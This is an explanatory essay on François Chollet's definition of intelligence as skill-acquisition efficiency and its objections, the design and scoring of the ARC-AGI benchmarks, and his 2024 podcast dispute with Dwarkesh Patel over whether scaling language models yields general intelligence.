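# Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and his case against scaling

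## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet is a French AI researcher and software engineer who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. In November 2019, while working at Google, he published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposed ranking AI systems by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. He argued that researchers had been wrong to rank systems by skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it gained that ability. With the definition he published a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a first attempt at a test.

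The leading AI systems today are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and often train further to reason or act. Much of their progress has come from scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), training data and computing power. Many researchers expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Chollet has argued that it adds skill without adding intelligence. The two sides also define AGI differently. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, describes the consensus definition as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and rejects it as a measure of intelligence. It defines AGI instead as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. A machine programmed to do every existing job but unable to learn a new one would meet the economic definition but not Chollet's.

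### Why skill is weak evidence of intelligence

Chess was the standard example long before language models. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game from nothing in a limited number of hours, so strong play is some evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's strong play is not, because its programmers can write the rules, the value of each piece and a fast search through possible moves directly into the software, and the general ability involved is then the programmers' own. Legg and Hutter (2007) made a similar observation in *Universal Intelligence* about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

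Training data can replace the programmers' knowledge. Given enough recorded positions, a program could play respectably by finding the one closest to the current position and copying the move. Developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill this way, as ARC Prize puts it, which hides how well the system itself generalizes. Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is relevant information new to the system that it receives while learning. The final score alone doesn't show whether a system learns well or had a lot of priors or experience.

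Chollet therefore distinguishes the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. The system goes through a curriculum, a sequence of training situations with feedback, and generates a program for the task. That program then responds to new situations, and a scoring function grades the responses. In these terms, Deep Blue was a skill program, and the intelligent system that produced it was a team of engineers at IBM. Chollet has described intelligence as a process and skill as its output. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique by the logician Yuri Gurevich, is written as a dialogue with a former student. The student objects that intelligence is more naturally a capacity and that the process is the acquiring of skill, but this does not affect the distinction between the system and its program.

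What the skill program has to cope with can be more or less new. Chollet sorts systems by degree of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations its makers worked out in full | A tic-tac-toe program that has gone through every possible game |
| Local | New instances of a known task, similar to the training examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
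| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

In 2019 he placed most machine learning at the local level.

Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new to the system and those that are new to its developers as well. Researchers usually test a machine-learning system on examples held back from training. This measures system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. But its developers may know exactly what kind of example is coming and may have designed the system around it. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Chollet wants tests to measure this, because otherwise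 the developers' foresight counts as the machine's intelligence.

### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty in bits

To turn the argument into a formula, Chollet needed a way to measure how much of a solution a system already has, and he took one from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data, also known as Kolmogorov complexity and written H, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a long random string, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. The relative version, H(a | b), is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b*, so it is small if *b* already contains most of *a*.

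Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill at a task, and let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Chollet divides each quantity by H(S), the size of S.

**Priors:** P = [H(S) − H(S | system before training)] / H(S)

**Experience:** E = the sum, over all training steps, of [H(S | system at that step) − H(S | system at that step, plus the new data)] / H(S)

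**Generalization difficulty:** GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system holds at the start, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). E counts, at each step, only the information in the data that is relevant to the solution and that the system lacks, so noise and anything already learned add nothing. Information that the system fails to learn is counted again when it reappears, so E can exceed 1. GD measures, from 0 to 1, the distance between the simplest program that fits the training examples and the program the task requires. In the developer-aware version, Chollet also supplies the system's initial state when measuring that distance, so that whatever the developers built in does not count as difficulty.

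The simplest rule that fits the examples can fail on new cases, which Chollet illustrates with three labeled points on a line. Suppose, with invented positions, that −1 is labeled "no" and that 1 and 2 are labeled "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if the number is above zero". If the actual task is "yes between 0 and 10", this rule gives the wrong answer at 11, and it doesn't record where the examples were. A longer program that stored the three points could at least detect that 11 is far from all of them. Chollet concludes that intelligence is more than compressing past data, because the shortest summary omits whatever made no difference before, some of which may be useful later.

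The full formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen scope of tasks is:

**Intelligence = average over tasks of [task value × skill threshold × the sum over successful curricula of (probability of the curriculum × GD / (P + E))]**

The task value is the weight the evaluator assigns to skill at the task. The skill threshold is the required level of performance. The successful curricula are all the courses of training after which the system reaches that level, each weighted by its probability. The main part of the formula is the fraction at the end, which grows when the task demands more than the training examples revealed and shrinks when the system needed more information, from either source, to reach the threshold.

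An invented example has one task, for which value times threshold equals 1. The task has a single curriculum, which is certain to occur, and a solution 100 bits long. Three systems all reach the threshold.

| System | P | E | GD | Score, GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| System built for the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

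The three systems would tie on an ordinary leaderboard. The slow learner needed 160 bits of relevant information and the fast one needed 80, so the slow learner scores a little over half as high. The third system started with 90 of the 100 bits, so it had very little to learn or generalize, and it scores an eighth as high as the fast learner.

P covers only information about the solution to the task at hand. If a system knows a great deal about Roman law and organic chemistry but none of it helps with a new puzzle, that knowledge barely raises P for the puzzle. So if one treats a trained model as the system at its starting point, having trained on much of the internet does not in itself lower its score. P depends on how much of the particular solution the model gained from that training. A model that has absorbed trillions of words would score well if it learned a truly unfamiliar task from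 two examples, but badly if it had already seen thousands of near-copies of the task. Outsiders seldom have the evidence about the training data needed to tell which has happened.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses a closely parallel measure for language models, the complexity of a task given a trained model, which can never exceed the complexity of the task alone. Subtracting the first complexity from the second gives Chollet's P before he divides by the length of the solution.

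The formula does not include computing power, time or energy. Chollet mentions these as other kinds of efficiency one might measure, but limits his definition to information. Searching through a million candidate programs before answering therefore does not lower a system's measured intelligence.

### The rival definition from Legg and Hutter

The best-known formal alternative is the older one. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, for them, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. They consider every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and add up the agent's expected rewards:

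**Υ(agent) = the sum over environments of [2^(−K(environment)) × expected total reward]**

K is again algorithmic complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, so an agent that assumes simple explanations does well on the weighted average.

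Deep Blue gets a very low Υ despite its skill at chess, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

Legg and Hutter's definition, unlike Chollet's, ignores where a system's breadth comes from. They consider an old thought experiment about a machine that is just a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers, and reply that if it succeeds across a huge range of environments, it is intelligent. They call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", and observe that nobody would rate a rat with human-level abilities as more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. For Chollet, the look-up table is the clearest case of skill without intelligence,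 because its priors cover everything and leave it nothing to generalize.

Like Chollet's measure, Legg and Hutter's Υ reflects how quickly an agent learns from data, because an agent that takes longer to work out its environment can lose reward in the meantime. Legg and Hutter say that a quick learner could be thought of as "data efficient". But Υ makes no deduction for what the agent knew beforehand. Someone who wants to know how a machine could help or harm them has good reason to prefer Υ. Chollet's measure is better suited to predicting how the machine will handle a task that nobody prepared it for.

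### Objections to the formula

No program can compute H for every input, so nobody can calculate P, E or GD exactly for a real task. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same defect, and they defend it by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. A definition may therefore be sound even though every practical test of it is partial. This defense also works for Chollet, who uses his formula to decide what a good test should control for, not to calculate scores.

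Gurevich finds the formalization unconvincing, and "not even sound in a sense". He points out that no computable function can approximate H to within a fixed error. If a computable function always came within N bits of H, subtracting N from it would give a computable lower bound on H. By a known theorem, every such bound has an upper limit, so H would have one too, but H is unbounded.

His other criticism is more serious. GD depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Theorists usually disregard this dependence because switching languages changes H by no more than a constant, but adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change the ratio greatly. Gurevich imagines a task where the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, so that GD is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, the same task has a GD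 of 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, so changing only the language takes it from trivial to almost maximally difficult.

Shifts much smaller than a million bits are enough to reorder the systems in the invented example. Adding 50 bits to every complexity there leaves priors and experience unchanged, because they are differences between complexities and the extra bits cancel, but it raises generalization difficulty from 40, 40 and 5 bits to 90, 90 and 55. The scores become 0.90 for the fast learner, 0.50 for the slow learner and 0.55 for the system built for the task, which now ranks above the slow learner. Gurevich accepts that fixing a language in advance, and choosing one with little built into it, works in principle, but the scores are then relative to that choice.

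Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a choice, that of the reference machine. They conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the measure is "entirely subjective" in this respect.

Several researchers have proposed measures that can be calculated. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues criticize Chollet's framework for providing no quantitative measure of generalization difficulty. They have systems write programs in a purpose-made language of connected blocks, compare each program with a reference solution, and estimate a task's difficulty from its distance to its nearest neighbors in the training set. This produces a score only for tasks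 that fit the language and already have a reference solution. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) stays closer to Chollet's idea and defines difficulty as the information a learner's built-in assumptions must supply beyond the training data.

In the most recent attempt, *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaces the bare-bones computer with a small language model as the reference machine, so that human culture is part of the language. A pattern such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" then has a short description, because the model assigns the words a high probability. He measures difficulty with a computable relative of H, due to Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Across twelve models, success fell as this difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. His scale measures how hard a pattern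 is to find and does not deduct for a model's relevant priors as Chollet's formula does, so it resembles the formula more than it implements it. He also remarks that in ARC the formalism "plays no operative role", since people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how humans performed. Gurevich had reached much the same view, that the mathematics serves as motivation and the approach does not rest on it. That seems right, because Chollet had made the full case for controlling for priors and experience before he introduced any equations.

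### Objections to the idea

The formula requires someone to choose which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one, and mathematics can't settle either choice. Chollet accepts this. In his view, intelligence is always relative to a scope, which should be stated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, raises the risk that tying the concept to a specific class of abstraction puzzle yields a measure of aptitude at that class of puzzle. This is a fair objection to using any single test in place of the definition, but not to the definition itself, which mentions no puzzles.

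Chollet wants to measure a human-like form of intelligence, with people as the reference point. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers this somewhat anthropocentric, and Legg and Hutter designed their measure to avoid it. Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding a long one, though the two problems look mathematically similar. He also argues that no intelligence can be universal, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter can answer that the theorem counts all problems equally, while their measure gives simple ones more weight. But their weighting depends on a reference machine that somebody has to choose, as Leike and Hutter showed. Both definitions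 therefore need a point of view, and Chollet's has the advantage that people can recognize it and test against it.

Chen also objects to treating intelligence as learning efficiency. Children learn faster than adults in many studies, so the definition would imply that intelligence declines with age. AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of items quickly, so the definition would rank them far above people. Learning curves also cross, as when one student reaches 90 percent mastery quickly and then stalls, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first.

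The objection about memorizing doesn't apply to Chollet's definition, because rote learning has a generalization difficulty near zero and so adds almost nothing to the score. Crossing curves do complicate the definition. Chollet fixes a skill threshold for each task, which gives a definite ranking, but the ranking may be different at another threshold. An adult usually brings more relevant knowledge to a task than a child does, which raises P, so the formula could well rank a ten-year-old above her parents. Whether that is absurd depends on how much of ordinary "intelligence" one takes to be accumulated knowledge. Psychologists call that part crystallized intelligence and have long distinguished it from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

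Gurevich put Chollet's definition to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010. Valiant granted that Chollet has a model but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" He doubted that any model could match a word as broad as intelligence. Gurevich has a similar doubt, though he finds it hard to deny that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet presents the definition as useful for directing research and comparing machines with people, and does not insist that it is the only correct one. He would presumably answer Valiant that Kasparov could adapt to a change in the rules of chess better than Deep Blue could.

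## How the ARC puzzles test for it

In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out an unstated rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced 1,000 of these puzzles, which his foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1. Each example is a pair of colored grids, an input and the output that the rule produces from it. In one of them, a red object moves toward a blue object until the two touch. Here is a miniature version with invented grids, where R is red, B is blue and dots are empty cells:

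```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
input     output       input     output       input     answer
. R . .   . . . .      . . . .   . . . .      . . B .   . . B .
. . . .   . . . .      . R . B   . . R B      . . . .   . . R .
. . . .   . R . .      . . . .   . . . .      . . . .   . . . .
. B . .   . B . .      . . . .   . . . .      . . R .   . . . .
```

The first demonstration fits the rule "move red down two cells", but in the second, red moves one cell to the right. The rule "move red until it touches blue" fits both demonstrations. In the test grid, blue is above red, an arrangement neither demonstration showed, so red has to move up.

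The solver sees only the input of the test pair and must build the output, choosing its height, width and the color of every cell. A single wrong cell means no credit. The solver gets three attempts and learns after each one only whether it was right. The real puzzles have 3.3 demonstrations on average, ten colors and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Chollet set aside 400 tasks for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation. A system's score is the percentage of evaluation tasks it solves.

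### From the definition to the design

Because nobody can fully measure a system's priors, Chollet tried to make them the same for everyone. ARC requires only core knowledge, the basic notions people have by early childhood. He lists the ideas that objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other on contact, along with goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives written English as an example of excluded knowledge, because a task in English would partly test whether the solver had learned the language.

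Each puzzle limits experience by giving every test-taker the same few demonstration pairs, with no way to ask for more. People also made most of the puzzles by hand, because if a single program had generated them all, a developer could have solved the whole test by reverse-engineering that program.

ARC requires developer-aware generalization because each task has its own rule and developers never see the private tasks, so they can't write the solutions into their software. In the terms of Chollet's definition, the rule for a puzzle is a skill program that the solver has to produce on the spot. Chollet therefore describes ARC as a test of program synthesis, which means building a program that meets a specification, in this case the demonstrations.

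### What the percentage leaves out

ARC scores are not calculated with Chollet's formula for intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had no measure of generalization difficulty for the puzzles, so an easy one counts as much as a hard one. A nearly correct answer gets no credit, just like a blank grid. Chollet worried that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too alike to rule out shortcuts. He also could not be sure that ARC captured innate human knowledge correctly, because psychologists are still working out what that knowledge is.

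A system's ARC score doesn't show whether it practiced on similar puzzles beforehand. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet conceded that some tasks were redundant, although each was supposed to be unique, and that some might resemble material online. The public tasks were also on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and he said language models had trained on them because developers use GitHub as training data.

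Keeping tasks private gives only partial protection. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that produced correct ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its color code. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

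Another shortcut was brute-force program search, which tries combinations of ready-made operations until one fits the demonstrations. The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20 percent of the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by this kind of search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, notes that most of the tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. Chollet's formula has no penalty for the search itself, but the operations count as priors because programmers wrote them with ARC in mind.

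The competitions also used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organizers disclosed about 10,000 scores on them, and entrants could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each one.

### How people score, and what ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet needed human results to support his claim that the puzzles require no special training, but his first evidence was thin. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, and two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. In 2024 he told Patel that average people scored about 85 percent.

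In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) found lower figures when they gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 online workers, about ten to twelve per task. With three attempts, the workers averaged 76.2 percent on the training tasks and 64.2 percent on the evaluation tasks. Many dropped out, so the evaluation figure could be anywhere from 55.9 to 68.9 percent, depending on how they would have done. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one worker found the solution. The workers spent over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six on evaluation tasks, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation puts the average for ARC-AGI-1 at about 30 seconds. Filling in grids by hand may account for some of this difference.

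ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but allowed only two attempts. Its designers tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve and combined several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the colored objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the color of a shape's outline can determine which side to stack it on. Some puzzles contain symbols whose meaning only the demonstrations reveal, such as a rectangle whose number of holes indicates which shapes should take its color. Chollet and colleagues say these tasks contain more information than the old ones. That makes the solutions longer, but it doesn't by itself raise generalization difficulty, which depends on how much of the solution the examples leave undetermined.

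The designers tested 407 people in person on a large pool of candidate tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. On the remaining tasks, people succeeded in 75 percent of attempts when the designers averaged by task, and in 66 percent when they counted each test grid separately. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives an average human score of 60 percent.

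ARC Prize's leaderboard nevertheless listed the human panel at 100 percent. This meant only that at least two people had solved each task, at least in part, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates that the average person would score 53 percent or lower on the semi-private set, the hidden tasks ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. By that estimate, a machine that scored 60 percent would have beaten the average participant while appearing to trail humans by 40 points.

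### ARC-AGI-3: scoring by the number of actions

In 2019 Chollet suggested a better format, in which the solver could request new cases and receive feedback until it answered reliably. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, moves toward this format. It has 135 simple games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. Players know which actions are available, but nobody tells them what the actions do or how to win.

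The foundation designed the games to test four abilities:

- **Exploration:** obtaining information by acting.
- **Modeling:** working out how the game responds, well enough to predict it.
- **Goal-setting:** identifying what to aim for without instructions.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They rejected a pair of games as too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test resembles the measures of complexity in Chollet's formula, but it is a weak filter, since even two identical games would only just meet the threshold.

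The scoring rule compares the system with people playing for the first time:

**Level score** = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

**Game score** = the sum of (level number × level score) / the sum of all level numbers, up to a maximum of the completed levels' share of that total

**Final score** = the average of the game scores

The human figure is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players completed it. An unfinished level scores zero. The text of the foundation's paper and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the limit, but the paper's equation also squares the 1.15, which would allow about 1.32.

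Suppose a system matches the human figure on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or 39 percent.

momom2, a LessWrong user, objects that squaring punishes below-human play for no reason. The foundation's reason is that without it, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still earn half the credit. Slow play can't explain the lowest scores, however. Testers stop a system at five times the human figure, so any completed level earns at least 4 percent. A system with a final score below 1 percent must therefore have failed to finish levels carrying more than three-quarters of the weight.

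momom2's complaint about the human baseline is stronger. The foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game, and kept a game only if at least two of them had finished every level. This is the basis for saying that humans can solve 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, and they add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42 percent. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The median also excludes anyone who failed the level, so a typical person would score well below 100 percent. momom2 roughly estimates the human average at 40 to 80 percent.

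The private games could give a different figure. The foundation's 2026 paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones for both people and AI. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

### How close this comes to measuring efficiency

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the number of actions as a measure of how much experience a system needed. The action count is therefore a rough stand-in for E, for experience, in Chollet's formula, which the grid puzzles held fixed and did not measure. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation had hoped the new score would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI.

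The number of actions is an imperfect stand-in for E, because it also includes the moves needed to finish a level once the player understands it. Suppose a level takes 20 moves for someone who already knows the game. A person who needs 30 has used 10 to learn, and a system that needs 40 has used 20, so the system's level score is 56 percent. If the minimum were 100 moves, the same amounts of learning would bring the totals to 110 and 120, and the score would be 84 percent. The foundation estimates these minimums but does not subtract them. An action that reveals nothing also counts in full, whereas E includes only relevant new information.

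*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this rule does not penalize thinking, which is consistent with the formula. Its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", raises a different concern. The foundation meant the challenge to be reasoning, but if results depend mainly on how well a system reads the grid, the score partly measures perception.

The scores still don't account for the prior knowledge that people or machines bring to the test. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players thinking aloud, and one of them took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games before rejecting the idea. Patel had similarly suggested in 2024 that people recognize a bouncing object partly because they have played games like Pong. Chollet replied that bouncing was core knowledge, most of which people learn in their first few years.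 Knowing about Mario pipes clearly isn't core knowledge, although the analogy didn't help the player in this case.

### Whether scores predict other abilities

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good intelligence test should have established validity, meaning a known statistical relationship between test scores and success at real tasks. He listed the lack of it among ARC's weaknesses. He was optimistic because ARC resembles IQ tests, and people's IQ scores predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But by his own argument about chess, what we can infer from a person's score may not hold for a machine. He called his expectations "highly speculative" and compared them to AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

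*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles. On text versions of the puzzles, the models approached and sometimes exceeded human accuracy. The paper distinguishes this performance from competence, the underlying ability that accuracy is supposed to reflect. For example, in a text version of the miniature puzzle, red might be 2 and blue 1. A model that had inferred "the larger number moves toward the smaller" would give the correct grid, but it would fail if red were 1 and blue 2.

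A lucky or superficial rule is less likely to succeed in ARC-AGI-3, because the player has to keep using it over many levels. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

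## The 2024 dispute over scaling: Chollet's case and Patel's replies

On June 11, 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to launch a contest with just over a million dollars in prizes for solving ARC. Language models were then close to perfect on some school-style tests but very poor at ARC. Chollet used his definition of intelligence to explain the difference, saying that scaling had made the models more skillful but no more intelligent. Patel said he was playing devil's advocate, and many of his arguments came from researchers he knew who expected AGI within a couple of years.

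### Retrieving a solution or building one

Chollet called language models "interpolative" memories. To interpolate is to estimate what lies between known points. Training fits an enormous curve to the data, and the model can then answer new questions that fall near what it has seen. In his account, the memory holds facts as well as procedures, which he called program templates.

Chollet and Patel disagreed over whether models had to reason to solve the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which they scored about 95 percent. In one problem, a class has 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the solver has to find how many are some other age. Patel thought this required reasoning because a model has to handle fractions and combine several calculations. Chollet thought a model could retrieve a template (take each fraction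 of the total, add the results, and subtract the sum from the total), put in the numbers and get 11. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he reserved a stronger sense of the word for building a new program out of pieces of old ones when no stored program fits. He considered this far harder and said language models did it very poorly.

This is why rising benchmark scores did not impress Chollet. Scaling laws relate the computing power used in training to performance, which has to be measured by some test. If a finite stock of templates is enough to pass the test, a bigger stock will raise the score even if the model is no better at solving unfamiliar problems.

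His most concrete example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. Chollet said that models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. If they had the general procedure, the size of the shift would make no difference. JWS (2024), who shares Chollet's doubts about scaling, reports in the forum post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* being skeptical of this claim at first, then finding it was true.

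Chollet told Patel that more training data would not close the gap because the world keeps changing. Many insects rely on behavior fixed by their genes. If the human environment were as predictable as theirs, evolution would have hard-coded human behavior too, and people would not need intelligence. He compared intelligence to finding a route across the map in a strategy game, where fog hides some areas and the information about others is out of date. A player with a complete map that never changed could memorize every route.

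Chollet used ARC as evidence that this mattered in practice. The rule behind each puzzle can be written as a short, simple computer program, but models with perhaps 100,000 times as much knowledge as a person could not find it. Patel suggested that the models failed because they received the grids as strings of digits, which people would struggle with too. Chollet answered that a model trained on some of the tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids and represent the rules. He concluded that the puzzles were hard for models because they were unfamiliar. He also said that a five-year-old could score over 50 percent, but offered no data for this. The closest study JWS could find gave a simplified test to children visiting a science museum in Amsterdam. Those aged about six and older outperformed the average language model.

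### Program search with a neural network as guide

Chollet wanted to combine neural networks with program search because their strengths are complementary. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. This method makes good use of computing power but needs a great many examples. Program search may need only one or two examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. ARC programmers typically gave their search programs 100 to 200 operations. With 150, there are about 500 million possible four-step sequences. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 625 sequences would remain.

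In the system he described to Patel, one neural network would propose the next step and another would judge whether the partial program looked promising or the search should back up. Networks would also supply common-sense knowledge and many of the building blocks. He compared this to proving a theorem, where a mathematician has an intuition about the shape of the proof and then works through the steps explicitly. He expected scaling neural networks to keep producing economic value, but he complained that language models had absorbed the money and attention that other ideas needed, and he called them an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

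### The case for scaling

Patel's best argument used something close to Chollet's own definition. He argued that larger models learn new things from fewer examples, so scaling seems to improve the efficiency that Chollet calls intelligence. Chollet accepted the observation. He said larger models have more reusable building blocks, which help as long as the new material resembles what the models have already learned. His formula doesn't settle whether scaling increases intelligence, because it credits a model for needing less experience but also counts building blocks that already contain part of the solution against it as priors.

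Patel's example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google had put a Kalamang grammar book and dictionary into the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 model, which could then translate the language although its training data contained none of it. Chollet said he assumed the model was reusing a suitable template from its vast training data. He added that if models could learn so efficiently, they would do well on ARC, which is much simpler than a language.

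Neither Chollet nor Patel could say which parts of the book the model had used. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the book's example translations separately from its explanations of grammar, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored translations by their overlap with a reference translation. From Kalamang into English, Flash scored 12.7 without help, 34.4 with the whole book, 34.7 with only the example translations (less than a fifth of the text), and 27.5 with only the rest of the book. When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model trained on the examples did almost as well as Gemini with the whole book.

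These results count against Patel's account of a model working out a language's structure from a description of it, at least for the cheaper model. They don't show that Chollet was right, because the model still used about 1,200 examples to learn something it could not have retrieved from memory, though it may have fitted the new words into a general template for translating.

Patel also thought Chollet was overestimating people. He argued that a baby would not learn mathematics from being shown the axioms of set theory, and that the years children spend on drills in pre-algebra, algebra and geometry look a lot like training on large amounts of data. Chollet agreed that people need this knowledge, and even said that school is mostly memorization, but he replied that people can also go beyond their memory when a situation calls for it, and that everyday life constantly requires this.

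Patel also made a more technical argument based on compression. A network learning a simple kind of arithmetic may at first memorize the training examples and then, after much more training, begin to get new ones right, which is called grokking. The general rule takes less room to store than a list of answers. Patel reasoned that because a model has a limited number of parameters and an enormous amount to learn, training should push it to find rules that cover a skill, then rules that cover many skills, and eventually to develop something like fluid intelligence.

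Chollet conceded most of this. Models have to compress, so they store reusable pieces of programs, and this "absolutely leads to generalization." But he thought they generalized only locally, to new cases similar to their training data, because a model was still a curve fitted to that data. His 2019 paper gives a better reason than the one he gave on the podcast. The simplest program that fits past examples may be far from the one a new task requires. But his formula doesn't imply that this distance must be large for the tasks people care about, or that a model trained on enough different tasks could not learn to cross it.

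Patel then asked why models could not be partway up a spectrum of intelligence that also includes people. People vary widely on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual-pattern IQ test, and those who do badly still have general intelligence. By his account, the models of 2024 had fewer than a trillion parameters, while a human brain has 10 to 30 trillion connections. When he said that language models were covering the earliest part of the spectrum, Chollet replied, "I think so."

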